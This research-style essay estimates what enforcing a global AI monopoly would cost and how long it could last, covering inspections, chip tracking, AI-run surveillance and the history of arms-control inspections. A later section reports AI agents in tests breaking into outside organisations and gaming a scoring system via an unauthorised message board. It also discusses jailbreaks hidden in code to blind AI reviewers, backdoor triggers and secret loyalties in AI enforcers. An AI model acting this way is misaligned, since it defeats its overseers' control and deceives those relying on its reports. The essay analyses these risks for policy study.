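The 1% is also an assumption. *OVIG* (2026), a method that re-runs random parts of a training run, added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the one-time work of calibrating the test. It detected every attack its developers tried. 14.3% of the whole $725 billion is $104 billion. That is probably near the upper limit, because OVIG is for training, and inspectors could check a smaller share of the answers that finished models produce. But an older method that replays the run exactly added 4.75 times as much computation as OVIG, or about 68%.

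The five largest owners hold only about 71% of the world's AI compute, so all buyers together may spend close to $1 trillion a year. Re-running 1% to 14.3% of their work would cost $10 billion to $140 billion a year, and this range applies to both broader regimes.

The US intelligence budget is the best guide to the cost of finding hidden sites. The model assumes that a monopolist would spend 1% to 10% of that amount on a frontier-only search, 5% to 50% on a search for small clusters, and 10% to 100% on a search for all hardware. Satellite images would be only a small part of the cost. At $15 per square kilometre, one pass over all land outside Antarctica costs about $2 billion.

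Public information costs even less to search. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes an IAEA database that collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day. Each analyst spends between five minutes and an hour a day sorting them. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build an equivalent for AI without any government's consent. Most of the money would go on informants, intercepted communications and investigators. Baker notes that the IAEA's original inspection system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, so a monopolist that economised on intelligence would take a known risk.

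Baker's design monitors chips and fabs with instruments on the chipmaking machines, checks on shipments at the factory gate, cameras on chips in transit and inspectors who watch old chips being destroyed. The world bought about 19 million H100-equivalents in the year to mid-2026. Registering that many at $10 to $100 each and keeping resident inspectors at 20 to 100 advanced fabs would cost $0.4 billion to $3 billion a year. Including 170 million graphics cards and 500 ordinary fabs would raise the total to between $0.8 billion and $15 billion. Keeping a record of every device would add at least $5 billion, at $1 a device, and at most about as much as private companies now spend complying with anti-money-laundering rules.

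The cost of response forces depends on what forces the monopolist already has. A state with a large military could assign part of it to this task for perhaps $10 billion a year. If the state had to expand its forces to confront nuclear powers, the cost could reach $100 billion a year, about what the US Congressional Budget Office expects the United States to spend annually on nuclear weapons. Police investigations of suspected small clusters would add $1 billion to $10 billion. In an all-hardware regime, home visits to check false alarms on 0.1% to 1% of devices would add about the same amount, at $200 per visit.

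The last term, lost benefits, requires a forecast of how much AI would have added to the economy. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American output by around 1% over ten years. In 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast a 7% rise in world output over a similar period. The model assumes a frontier-only regime blocks between 10% of the lower gain and 50% of the higher one by its tenth year. The range is wide because the loss depends on how freely the monopolist sells its own AI. The shares are 20% and 75% for the small-cluster regime, and 30% and 100% for the all-hardware regime.

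| Billions of dollars a year | Frontier-only | Small-cluster | All-hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks at declared sites and devices | 0.2–10 | 0.5–50 | 27–315 |
| Re-running workloads | 7–100 | 10–140 | 10–140 |
| Searching for hidden sites | 1–10 | 5–50 | 10–100 |
| Tracking chips and fabs | 0.4–3 | 0.8–15 | 6–220 |
| Response forces | 10–100 | 11–110 | 12–120 |
| Subtotal: monitoring and enforcement | 19–220 | 27–370 | 65–900 |
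| Lost benefits in year ten | 120–4,200 | 240–6,300 | 360–8,400 |
| Total | 140–4,400 | 270–6,700 | 430–9,300 |
| Total as a share of world output | 0.1–3.7% | 0.2–5.6% | 0.4–7.7% |

Excluding lost benefits, a frontier-only regime would cost between 3% and 30% of the four companies' capital spending, and less than 0.2% of world output. An all-hardware regime could cost more than those companies invest, but still less than 1% of world output. A rich state could afford any of the three regimes if it considered the monopoly vital.

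### What the answer depends on

Lost benefits are the largest cost in every regime, even when every figure is estimated low. In a frontier-only regime, response forces and re-running workloads make up about 90% of government spending. Inspectors at declared sites account for less than 5%, so doubling their number would barely change the total. In an all-hardware regime, more than half of government spending goes to monitoring individual devices and recording who owns them.

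The totals are most sensitive to three monitoring assumptions. Each additional percentage point of re-run work adds about $7 billion in a frontier-only regime, and each additional dollar per device adds $5 billion in an all-hardware regime. The compute threshold matters more than either, because it determines which of these regimes the monopolist needs. If algorithmic progress cuts the threshold to a third each year, the number of chips that inspectors must examine under Baker's formula triples each year. A frontier-only budget would then be enough only until someone could train a dangerous model on a small cluster.

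Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers at all, and say that doing so would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. If they are right, a monopolist could spend $900 billion a year trying to monitor all hardware and still miss a project that threatened its monopoly.

### Bostrom's estimate for watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom put the cost of an even broader form of surveillance at less than 1% of world output. He imagined a world in which technology lets small groups cause mass destruction, and asked what it might take to prevent every attempt. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would screen the recordings, and officers would review anything suspicious and send help or police. Bostrom also discussed the danger that the system would be abused.

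One percent of today's world output is $1.2 trillion, or about $145 for each person on Earth. If the tag and its connection cost $50 a year, $95 per person is left for staff. An officer who costs $20,000 a year would then have to cover about 210 people, and the system would need around 40 million officers. That seems possible if software does nearly all the watching. If each officer covered only 20 people, staff alone would cost about 7% of world output. Bostrom's estimate therefore depends on good automated screening, which could also make monitoring chips cheaper.

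An all-hardware regime would monitor computers instead of people, so it makes sense that its modeled monitoring cost is somewhat below Bostrom's limit. Neither calculation includes a price for the loss of privacy.

### How much would safety be worth?

Even a large budget could be worthwhile if it prevented a catastrophe. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has tried to estimate how much society should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. His reasoning, as Gilson (2026) explains it, starts from the $10 million that the US government typically uses as the value of a statistical life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to a person, which is more than America's annual output per head of about $86,000. A society that could remove a 1% risk of extinction should therefore be willing to make a one-time payment of more than a year's income.

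Jones compares this with the pandemic, when he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to slow a disease with a death rate of around 0.3%. For AI, he concludes that the country should spend at least 1% of its output each year, or more than $310 billion. He ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk, its timing and how well spending would reduce it. The best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8% of output and exceeded 20% in some scenarios. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending would not work.

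*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches an even larger number with a different model. It compares a future with risky AI to one in which AI is certainly safe but people pay a fixed share of their consumption every year, forever. Even if the estimated danger is only around 1%, a planner acting for everyone would pay at least 10% of consumption. The result depends on two assumptions. One is that the payment removes the risk completely. The other, which is optimistic, is that AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, making the future much more valuable.

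Both results would justify every monitoring budget in the table if monitoring removed the risk. But Jones had in mind measures such as safety research, perhaps funded by a tax on GPUs, and international agreements like those on nuclear weapons. A monopoly would leave the monopolist's own AI in place, so if half of the danger came from that AI, even perfect enforcement could remove only the other half. The monopolist might also take greater risks once it had no competitors to learn from or outside researchers to check its work. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that this literature assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and doesn't examine whether it would have a reason to.

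Jones's calculation therefore supports spending a great deal on whatever reduces the risk most. Whether that is a monopoly depends on how much safer its AI would be than everyone else's, and on whether a cheaper arrangement, such as a treaty, could reduce the risk as much.

### Why the largest costs may not be in the budget

The lost benefits of blocked AI could exceed the cost of monitoring. Monitoring costs rise with the number of sites and devices, while lost benefits rise with the size of the whole economy and accumulate. If open competition would have added even 0.1 percentage points to growth each year, world output would be about 1% lower after ten years, a loss of $1.2 trillion a year, which is more than the highest monitoring budget in the table. If AI produced the 30% growth assumed in *The Economics of p(doom)* instead of an ordinary 3%, delaying it by a single year would cost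 about 27% of world output.

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes a related point about political resistance by comparing Nvidia with the market for CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals that governments agreed to phase out in 1987. The CFC market was worth around $10 billion at the time, while Nvidia's shares alone are worth about $4 trillion. This exaggerates the difference because it compares a year's sales with the value of a company. A fairer comparison is $725 billion of capital spending in one year, which is still more than 70 times the CFC market.

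These losses could be smaller than the table shows. Scher and colleagues would let existing AI stay in use and exempt specialised applications such as self-driving cars, though they accept that their treaty would forgo beneficial AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. A monopolist could also sell access to its best models. Part of the price would be profit, which transfers money from customers to the monopolist without making the world poorer. A monopolist that charged high prices or refused to sell to some countries would do more damage, because people would go without services that cost little to provide. The table also includes only the benefits of blocked AI. If some of that AI would have caused disasters, the true loss is lower, and blocking it could even be a net gain.

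War does not appear in the table, but a small chance of it is expensive. Suppose a war between nuclear powers killed 100 million people, and that a life is valued at $2 million, below the American figure because governments in poorer countries use lower ones. The deaths alone would represent a loss of $200 trillion. The expected annual cost is:

extra chance of war per year × loss from the war

If enforcing the monopoly added a one in 10,000 chance each year of a war costing $200 trillion, the expected annual cost would be $20 billion, about the same as the low budget for a frontier-only regime. At one in 1,000, it would be $200 billion, close to the high budget. A monopolist that repeatedly struck data centers in nuclear-armed states could easily raise the risk above one in 1,000.

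If an unrestrained AI race would push the great powers toward war, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear, a monopoly that ended the race might instead reduce the risk. It would be much more likely to do so if every nuclear power had accepted it than if it had to threaten them.

The monopolist would bear only some of these costs. It would pay for inspectors, re-runs and forces, while companies and consumers in other countries would lose most of the benefits, and people everywhere would share the danger of war. If the monopolist earned $220 billion a year from selling AI that nobody else could offer, a frontier-only regime would have no net cost to it, even though the world as a whole might be losing trillions.

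## Would AI-run surveillance make enforcement cheap?

Based on the rough cost estimate above, AI would save the most money in the regimes that watch the most people. It could take over much of the work of checking declared sites, searching for hidden ones and tracking chips. Those tasks account for about a tenth of monitoring and enforcement spending in a frontier-only regime, at least a quarter in most versions of a small-cluster regime, and around two-thirds in an all-hardware regime. AI would do little to cut the cost of re-running workloads, which uses computing power, or of keeping strike forces ready.

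### What AI already does

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite images for the US government, said in 2025 that it had begun to distribute some products that no human analyst had worked on. Using AI to read the images is cheap. A square kilometre at a resolution of 50 centimetres is four million pixels, or very roughly 5,000 tokens for a language model. At $1 per million tokens, analyzing images of all of China once would cost about $50,000, compared with at least $144 million for the images themselves. Accuracy is a bigger problem than price. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that the US military's Maven software correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Current software is probably better, but a small data center in an ordinary building has fewer visible features to identify it than a tank does.

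Maven still saved a lot of labour. CSET found in 2024 that an army unit of about 20 people using it could match the targeting work that took more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The bank HSBC says that its AI system screens about 900 million transactions a month and finds two to four times as much suspicious activity as its old system, with 60% fewer false alarms. Those figures are self-reported, but a monopolist could apply similar software to customs declarations and chip sales.

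Listening to intercepted calls is also becoming cheap. The Guardian reported in 2025 that Israel's signals intelligence unit had been training a language model on intercepted Arabic conversations. Commercial automated transcription costs as little as $0.003 a minute, so transcribing a million hours of calls would cost about $180,000. Paying people $20 an hour to listen to them once would cost $20 million.

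Scher (2026) proposes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that AI screen all code written at laboratories capable of forbidden research, and perhaps their experiment logs and documents. Companies already use similar tools, such as Claude Code Review, to find bugs, though these would need adapting. When Anthropic launched that tool in March 2026, it said a review would cost $15–25 on average. A laboratory that made 1,000 code changes a day could have them all reviewed for about $7 million a year, less than the cost of keeping two inspectors there around the clock.

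AI can also conduct interviews. The economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel reported in 2025 that an AI voice agent had interviewed tens of thousands of job applicants, who were 12% more likely to receive an offer than applicants interviewed by human recruiters. But an engineer on a covert project, unlike a job applicant, would try to reveal nothing. For physical checks, some data centers already use four-legged patrol robots, which start at about $75,000. A robot with a camera could read the serial numbers on a rack if the owner let it in.

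### Price per token and price per finished task

Stanford's AI Index calculated that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between late 2022 and late 2024. Epoch AI found that prices fall between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. An inspection agency, however, pays for finished tasks:

cost per finished task = (tokens × price per token + checking time × hourly wage) ÷ share of attempts that succeed

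Suppose an AI report uses $2 worth of tokens, a person paid $100 an hour takes half an hour to check it, and 80% of reports are good enough. Each usable report then costs $65. If tokens became ten times cheaper, a usable report would still cost almost $63.

Estimates of how much AI saves vary, partly because they count different things. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that its best models could do a range of professional tasks about 100 times more cheaply than experts, but it counted only the price of running the models, not the time people spent checking and correcting the results. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford found that AI agents cost 90–96% less than human workers but produced worse work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, ran a trial in early 2025 in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Its later data pointed to a speed-up, but METR considered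 them unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to do any tasks without AI. All of these results are older than today's strongest models.

Automating a task is cheapest when a machine can confirm the answer. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in real software, at an average cost of about $150 per task. A program could test whether each flaw was real. But an agency couldn't run a program to confirm that a suspected data center exists, so it would need a trusted human or other evidence.

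### Ten violators among a million sites

Suppose 10 violators are hidden among 1,000,000 sites, and an AI test gives the right answer 99% of the time for guilty and innocent sites alike. It will probably flag all 10 violators, but it will also flag 1% of the innocent sites, or about 10,000, so only about one in a thousand flagged sites will be guilty.

Screening a million sites at $10 each would cost $10 million. If it flagged 10,000 of them and two inspectors spent a day at each, at the IAEA's cost of about $14,000 per inspector-day, the follow-up would cost $280 million. Free screening would cut the total by about 3%.

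AI would save much more if it could also do part of the follow-up. The table assumes that an AI review of a flagged site costs $150, as in the DARPA contest, and that inspectors who visit a site always reach the right answer.

| Method | Cost per search | Innocent sites visited | Chance of catching all ten violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 99% accurate test, then inspectors | $290 million | 10,000 | 90% |
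| The same test, a 99% accurate AI review, then inspectors | $15 million | 100 | 82% |
| Three AI tests that each catch 99.9% of violators and wrongly flag 5% of innocent sites, then inspectors | $22 million | 125 | 97% |

A second review saves a lot of money but misses more violators, as in the earlier example of a search for one hidden building. The last method avoids this because cheap reviews let the monopolist use tests that flag more readily and accept many more false alarms at the start. Repeating the search every 100 days would cost about $80 million a year, compared with $1 billion for the first method.

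These savings again assume that the tests are independent. Suppose half of the wrongly flagged sites would fool any AI reviewer because they look like covert projects from outside. The second method would then send inspectors to about 5,000 innocent sites and cost more than $150 million. A reviewer needs new information to do better, such as an equipment list or a look inside. Nobody has shown that any remote test for small hidden data centers is 99% accurate.

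Investigators could also start with a shorter list of people. *Espionage in Our AI Future* gives the example of a spy who leaves a message in a discarded paper cup. No surveillance system could pick out that cup from all the others dropped in a city every day, but a security service could examine every cup dropped by someone it already suspected of spying. Similarly, a monopolist could start with about 30,000 people who have the skills to advance AI. A 99% accurate test would wrongly flag only about 300 of them, but this approach would miss projects staffed by people not on the list.

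Lie detection would also produce false alarms. Thomas Mulligan, the former CIA officer who wrote the article, cites a 2025 system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, but he expects it to do worse in the field. Even at 98% accuracy, interviews with 30,000 researchers would mark about 600 truthful people as liars.

### The case for cheap permanence

Surveillance states have needed many loyal employees. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, or one for every 180. Even the system of wearable cameras that Bostrom (2019) imagined would need human officers. He points out that the authorities would not have to break encryption, because the cameras would show what people typed and what was on their screens. A monopolist with such a system would not need to inspect any chips to see an engineer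 start a forbidden training run.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes enforcement in which AI replaces the officers too. The paper assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. An institution with enough loyal AGI systems would not need human soldiers, administrators or factory workers, so people could no longer weaken it by striking or refusing orders. Opponents would have to attack it, and it could use AI to watch for attacks. It could assign an AI to every person, though the paper argues that much less would probably be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from settling in space beyond its reach.

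The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of what AI monitoring would cost. In 2022, renting eight Nvidia A100 chips cost about $10 an hour, and together they probably do as much computing as a human brain or more. If a human-level AI could run on them, running it all year would cost about $88,000, less than 1% of the cost of two resident inspectors. Running one for each of the world's 8.2 billion people would cost about $720 trillion a year, six times world output. The paper notes that the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so after ten years the cost would be between 2% and 100% of today's world output. Watching everyone this closely would therefore require much cheaper computing or a much richer economy, but watching a few thousand data centers would be affordable almost immediately.

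AI enforcers could also keep their goals unchanged. The institution could store exact copies of a trusted system, restart from them regularly, and have several copies vote on difficult decisions. If each of 11 copies independently made a wrong decision 1% of the time, a majority would be wrong less than once in two billion votes.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that this would be feasible, not that it is likely. They accept that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, though they think enough time and effort could solve the problem. They also assume an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Its AI must be at the cutting edge, because a weaker system might not understand what a stronger one was doing, and they suggest that the institution might ban any AI superior to its own. The argument therefore applies best to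 a monopolist that is already dominant. It is much less useful for judging whether a monopolist could subdue China or another nuclear power.

### When violators have AI too

A covert project could use AI to deceive the enforcers. Mulligan imagines a country that makes ten convincing fake phone calls for every real one worth intercepting. AI could transcribe each call for a few cents, but the transcripts alone might not show which one in eleven was real. Fake informants would also become more common, since a language model can invent a plausible job history, colleagues and secrets. A monopolist that offered rewards for tips would probably attract many such informants.

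The fake calls are one reason he expects human sources to become more valuable. A person inside an organisation can say which calls are real, and may know about plans that nobody has put on a networked computer. His other reason is that cheap technical collection will stop giving any country an advantage. This reason is weaker under a monopoly, because the monopolist would have better AI than anyone else. Fake evidence would still be a problem, and recruiting a trustworthy source inside a hostile state would still be slow and expensive.

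AI also makes research easier to hide. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two major models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Testing an idea at larger scale takes more chips, but the early work could be almost undetectable, especially if copies of an AI did it instead of people, who might reveal it. A law could still discourage many legitimate researchers. Scher guesses that a ban would cut effort on frontier AI research to 1–10% of its former level.

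### Getting into the building

Analysis cannot replace access to a site whose owner refuses entry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since 1978, but those plants need its licence to operate. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

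Robots and sensors, like human inspectors, can be refused entry to a site. Scher and Thiergart expect a lack of political will and loss of privacy to be large barriers even to agreed inspections of military production sites. MIRI's draft treaty would require owners to switch off chips that existing methods cannot check, but inspectors or approved devices would still need access to confirm that the chips stayed off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a framework for auditing AI whose strictest level combines short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The framework's developers say this level is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

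AI could help choose which sites are worth entering by force, and could perhaps persuade some owners to grant access. Using force would still be expensive and could still provoke retaliation.

### Can anyone trust the enforcers?

An AI that reads all of a laboratory's code is useful to inspectors only if it reports honestly. Scher says the AI must be competent, must not try to sabotage the checks, and must resist jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model ignore its instructions. A laboratory might hide a jailbreak in its code that tells the AI to report no problems. The inspectors also need proof that the review takes place every time.

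In 2026 AI agents exceeded their authority several times. METR reported in August that agents OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part, coordinating through an unauthorised message board. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test awarded points. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly.

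An AI inspector would have access to many organisations' computers, and its developers might reward it for the number of violations it found. If it broke into a military network without permission, the country that owned the network would probably treat the intrusion as an attack by the monopolist. Requiring a person to approve each intrusion would reduce the danger but bring back some of the labour cost.

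*AGI and Lock-in* proposes testing enforcers in simulated crises, examining their internal computations and keeping them under supervision. It acknowledges that testers cannot simulate every input. A system could behave well in every test and misbehave only when it saw something testers could not produce, such as the solution to a mathematical problem that nobody could solve at the time. A rival who planted such a trigger during training could disable some of the enforcers years later. Voting would not help if all 11 copies had the same flaw, because they would fail together.

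The AI systems doing the enforcement might also be loyal to the wrong person. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on LessWrong, lists secret loyalties and enhanced surveillance among the ways AI could help someone impose totalitarian rule. A system with a secret loyalty has hidden objectives that favour a particular person or group. The post recommends auditing AI systems for such loyalties, but under a monopoly the auditors might work for the person they should be investigating. Human enforcers can refuse an order. On 9 October 1989 the security forces in Leipzig let about 70,000 protesters march, and the East German government fell within weeks. An enforcement system that didn't depend on loyal staff would remove that check.

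### Limits on abuse

Most proposals try to protect privacy by keeping monitoring narrow. Baker and colleagues note that the limited scope of their scheme also reduces the risk of government overreach. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes inspecting only the largest clusters and protecting trade secrets. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) does not analyze gaming cards, ordinary processors, or the legal and sovereignty problems of enforcement. A monopolist could start within these limits, but algorithmic progress would give it a reason to abandon them.

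AI inspectors could make the checks less intrusive. Scher wants the AI code reviewer to report only findings about compliance, so that human inspectors never see the laboratory's methods. Baker and colleagues compare three kinds of auditor. A fixed program reveals little, but its designers have to foresee every case. A human auditor can follow up a surprising result, but will remember any secrets. An AI auditor can also investigate, and the inspectors can wipe its memory afterwards, though Baker and colleagues say it is unclear when AI will be reliable enough. Both sides would have to believe that the memory had been wiped, which is easier when they control the computer jointly. Scher adds that if AI systems do most AI research, governments could monitor them instead of people, which would raise fewer legal and moral objections.

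His possible methods for monitoring the human researchers include employee-monitoring software, polygraphs and sting operations, though he says some may turn out to be undesirable. Penalties could include prison. Fear of surveillance can also deter people who have done nothing wrong. One study found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about 20% after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013. Scientists might similarly avoid permitted research that looked too much like forbidden work.

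Automation can also make false accusations cheap. From 2015 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to compare welfare payments with tax records. The scheme increased checks from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week, largely because staff no longer investigated each case, and recipients had to prove that they owed nothing. The method of calculating debts was unlawful, and the government wrongly demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people before it ended the scheme. A monopolist could cut costs in the same way, by making each of the 10,000 flagged owners prove their innocence.

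Bostrom expects that if terrorists had destroyed several cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The single test in the example above flags a thousand innocent sites for each violator, ten times that ratio, and a monopolist might have no disaster to justify harsh measures.

Bostrom also considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it unused until an emergency, but admits that this could make oppression more likely. Such a system could help a despot survive a rebellion, make people more conformist and leave dissenters nowhere to hide. If the wrong people controlled a world government, they might never allow the experiments that would show a better way to govern. Bostrom does not say whether, overall, the protection would be worth these dangers, and told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that his paper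 "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

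## Could enforcement last forever?

Cheap surveillance would help a monopolist pay for enforcement, but a permanent monopoly would also need an almost perfect record. Let h be the chance that, in a given year, someone builds forbidden AI before the monopolist can stop them. If h is the same every year and each year is independent of the others, the chance that the monopoly lasts T years is:

(1 − h)ᵀ

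| Yearly chance of failure (h) | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 99% | 90% |

For the monopoly to have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, h would have to be about 1 in 9,500. If one covert project started each year, the monopolist would have to stop 99.99% of them. If one started each decade, it would have to stop 99.9%. In the earlier example, a search with three good tests found a hidden site 86% of the time.

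Nobody knows what h, the annual chance that enforcement fails, would be, and estimating it from experience would take a very long time. Even if h were 10%, there would be a 4% chance of 30 years without a failure. To rule out an annual risk above 1 in 9,500 with the same 96% confidence, the monopolist would need about 30,000 years without a failure.

### Why the risk has to keep falling

If the yearly chance of failure, h, stays constant, the monopoly's chance of survival shrinks toward zero over time, however small h is. The monopoly can last forever only if h keeps falling fast enough. If h started at 1% and fell by a twentieth each year, the chance of never failing would be about 82%.

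Some trends would help the monopolist, such as old chips wearing out and its surveillance improving. Algorithmic progress and the spread of chipmaking skill would work against it. If h, the annual chance that the monopoly ends, started at 0.1% and grew by a tenth each year, the monopoly would have a 30% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 95% if h stayed at 0.1%.

A monopolist that monitors training compute may also miss a covert project that becomes more dangerous without crossing a training threshold. Daley does not expect training compute to remain a good proxy for capability, because reasoning models can gain new abilities by doing more computation for each answer, with no new training run.

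### Are the years independent?

A covert project keeps both its progress and its hiding place from year to year. The AI Futures Project calculated that a project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If investigators had an independent 20% chance of finding it each year, it would have only an 11% chance of staying hidden for ten years. But if they missed it in the first year because it was deep underground and its staff were loyal, they would probably miss it in the second year for the same reasons. In the extreme case, where a project missed in the first year is never found, its chance of staying hidden would be 80%.

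Failures can also happen together. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan treats the collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically a single data point about how long totalitarian regimes last, because the countries' fates were closely connected. Similarly, one leaked training method would help every covert project at once.

Dependence between years can make a monopoly more durable too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the monopoly is perfectly secure and a 50% chance that it fails at a rate of 2% a year. The average risk in the first year is 1%, but the monopoly has a 57% chance of lasting a century and a 50% chance of lasting a thousand years. With a constant risk of 1% a year, those chances would be 37% and 0.004%. Over very long periods, the monopoly's chance of surviving therefore depends mostly on how likely it is that nearly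 perfect enforcement is possible.

### Stopping every project or staying ahead

The value of h also depends on what counts as a failure. Suppose one covert project starts each year and has a 5% chance of building forbidden AI. If any success ends the monopoly, h is 5%, and the monopoly has a 0.6% chance of lasting a century. If only one success in a hundred could threaten the monopolist's power, h is 0.05%, and the chance is 95%.

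People who think the monopolist only has to stay ahead assume that a late, small project could not turn a clever model into power quickly. The project would need factories, robots and weapons, and the monopolist would probably see these being built and could bomb them. This argument is strongest in a world with few advanced chips and robots outside the monopolist's control. If the monopolist sold its AI widely and the world filled with automated factories, a covert system might try to take over what already existed, and would have much less to build.

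Staying ahead would also stop working if AI progress reached a ceiling, because a rival could then eventually close the gap.

The case for stopping every project rests on harms that do not depend on who is ahead, such as a biological weapon made with a weak model, and on the risk that a covert project's AI improves itself so quickly that a few years' lead no longer matters. Nobody has settled how likely either is. An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people and leave the monopolist in power, so the monopoly could last and still fail at the task that justified it.

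A monopolist that wanted power for its own sake could accept that outcome, but one that claimed to be protecting the world could not.

### How inspections have ended

So far h has covered only covert projects that slip past a working system. The system can also stop working, and the record of arms inspections suggests this may be the larger danger.

| Inspections | Started | Stopped | What happened |
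|---|---|---|---|
| UN weapons inspections in Iraq | 1991 | December 1998 | Iraq stopped cooperating, and the United States and Britain bombed it |
| IAEA monitoring of North Korea's plutonium freeze | 1994 | December 2002 | The agreement collapsed and North Korea expelled the inspectors |
| US and Russian inspections under New START | 2011 | March 2020 | The pandemic, then the war in Ukraine |
| Extra IAEA access under Iran's nuclear deal | January 2016 | February 2021 | The United States left the deal, and Iran later withdrew the access |

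These arrangements lasted between five and nine years, but they are a biased sample because they all ended. The IAEA still drew conclusions about nuclear material in 179 states last year, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. But most of those states do not want a bomb, and a monopolist's problem would be the few that badly wanted advanced AI.

The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before the bombing, and did not return until November 2002. Without access, foreign governments relied on old information and unreliable sources, which contributed to the mistaken case for the 2003 invasion.

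New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* explains that the two countries paused on-site inspections because of COVID-19 and were discussing how to resume them when Russia broke off the talks in August 2022. In February 2023 Putin suspended the treaty. His conditions for returning, as Bugos (2023) reported in *Russia Suspends New START*, included an end to American support for Ukraine, which had nothing to do with how well the inspections worked. Russia also stopped sharing data and attending the commission that settled technical disputes, but said it would keep to the limits on weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The limits thus remained for three years without the treaty's means of checking them, until the treaty expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein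 (2026), in the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

Even an orderly replacement of one treaty with another can leave a gap. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the treaty before New START expired in December 2009, and New START took effect in February 2011. A covert AI project could complete four 100-day training runs in a 14-month gap.

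The IAEA withdrew its remaining inspectors from Iran in June 2025 because of the Israeli and American bombing. In the third quarter of 2026, its inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant, according to Murphy (2026), *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The United States, Britain, France and Germany complained in November that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's enriched uranium for a year and a half. Continuity of knowledge is the unbroken chain of measurements, seals and camera recordings that lets inspectors know where material is without weighing it all again. The agency now says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of its declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

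A chip registry would have the same weakness. After 18 months without access, inspectors would not know which chips had moved, and if the compute requirement fell threefold a year, a covert project would by then need only a fifth as many chips. Force can also end the monitoring it is meant to support. In both Iraq and Iran, inspectors left when bombing began or was about to begin.

All of these countries had agreed to inspections or had to accept them after losing a war. A monopolist could not count on consent but might be strong enough to force its way back in, so the comparison only partly applies.

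### Money, quiet years and insiders

A monopolist could also let its own monitoring system decay. After 30 years without a known violation, a finance minister would reasonably question whether inspections were still needed. The IAEA's budget is already frozen while its workload grows, even though the danger of nuclear weapons is much better known than the danger of a covert AI project would be.

The phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals shows why monitoring has to continue after a problem seems solved. Countries had agreed to end production of CFC-11, a gas used in refrigeration and foam, by 2010. Because scientists were still measuring the air, they discovered in 2018 that emissions had been rising since about 2013. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. But the violation had gone unnoticed for about five years, which would be far too long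 for AI.

Coalitions can also split. After the inspectors left Iraq, the Security Council took a year to agree on a new inspection body, and China, France and Russia abstained in the vote. If a monopoly depended on ten governments and each had a 1% chance of leaving in any year, there would be a 92% chance that at least one left within 25 years. Losing one member might not matter in most cases, but losing the Netherlands could mean losing ASML.

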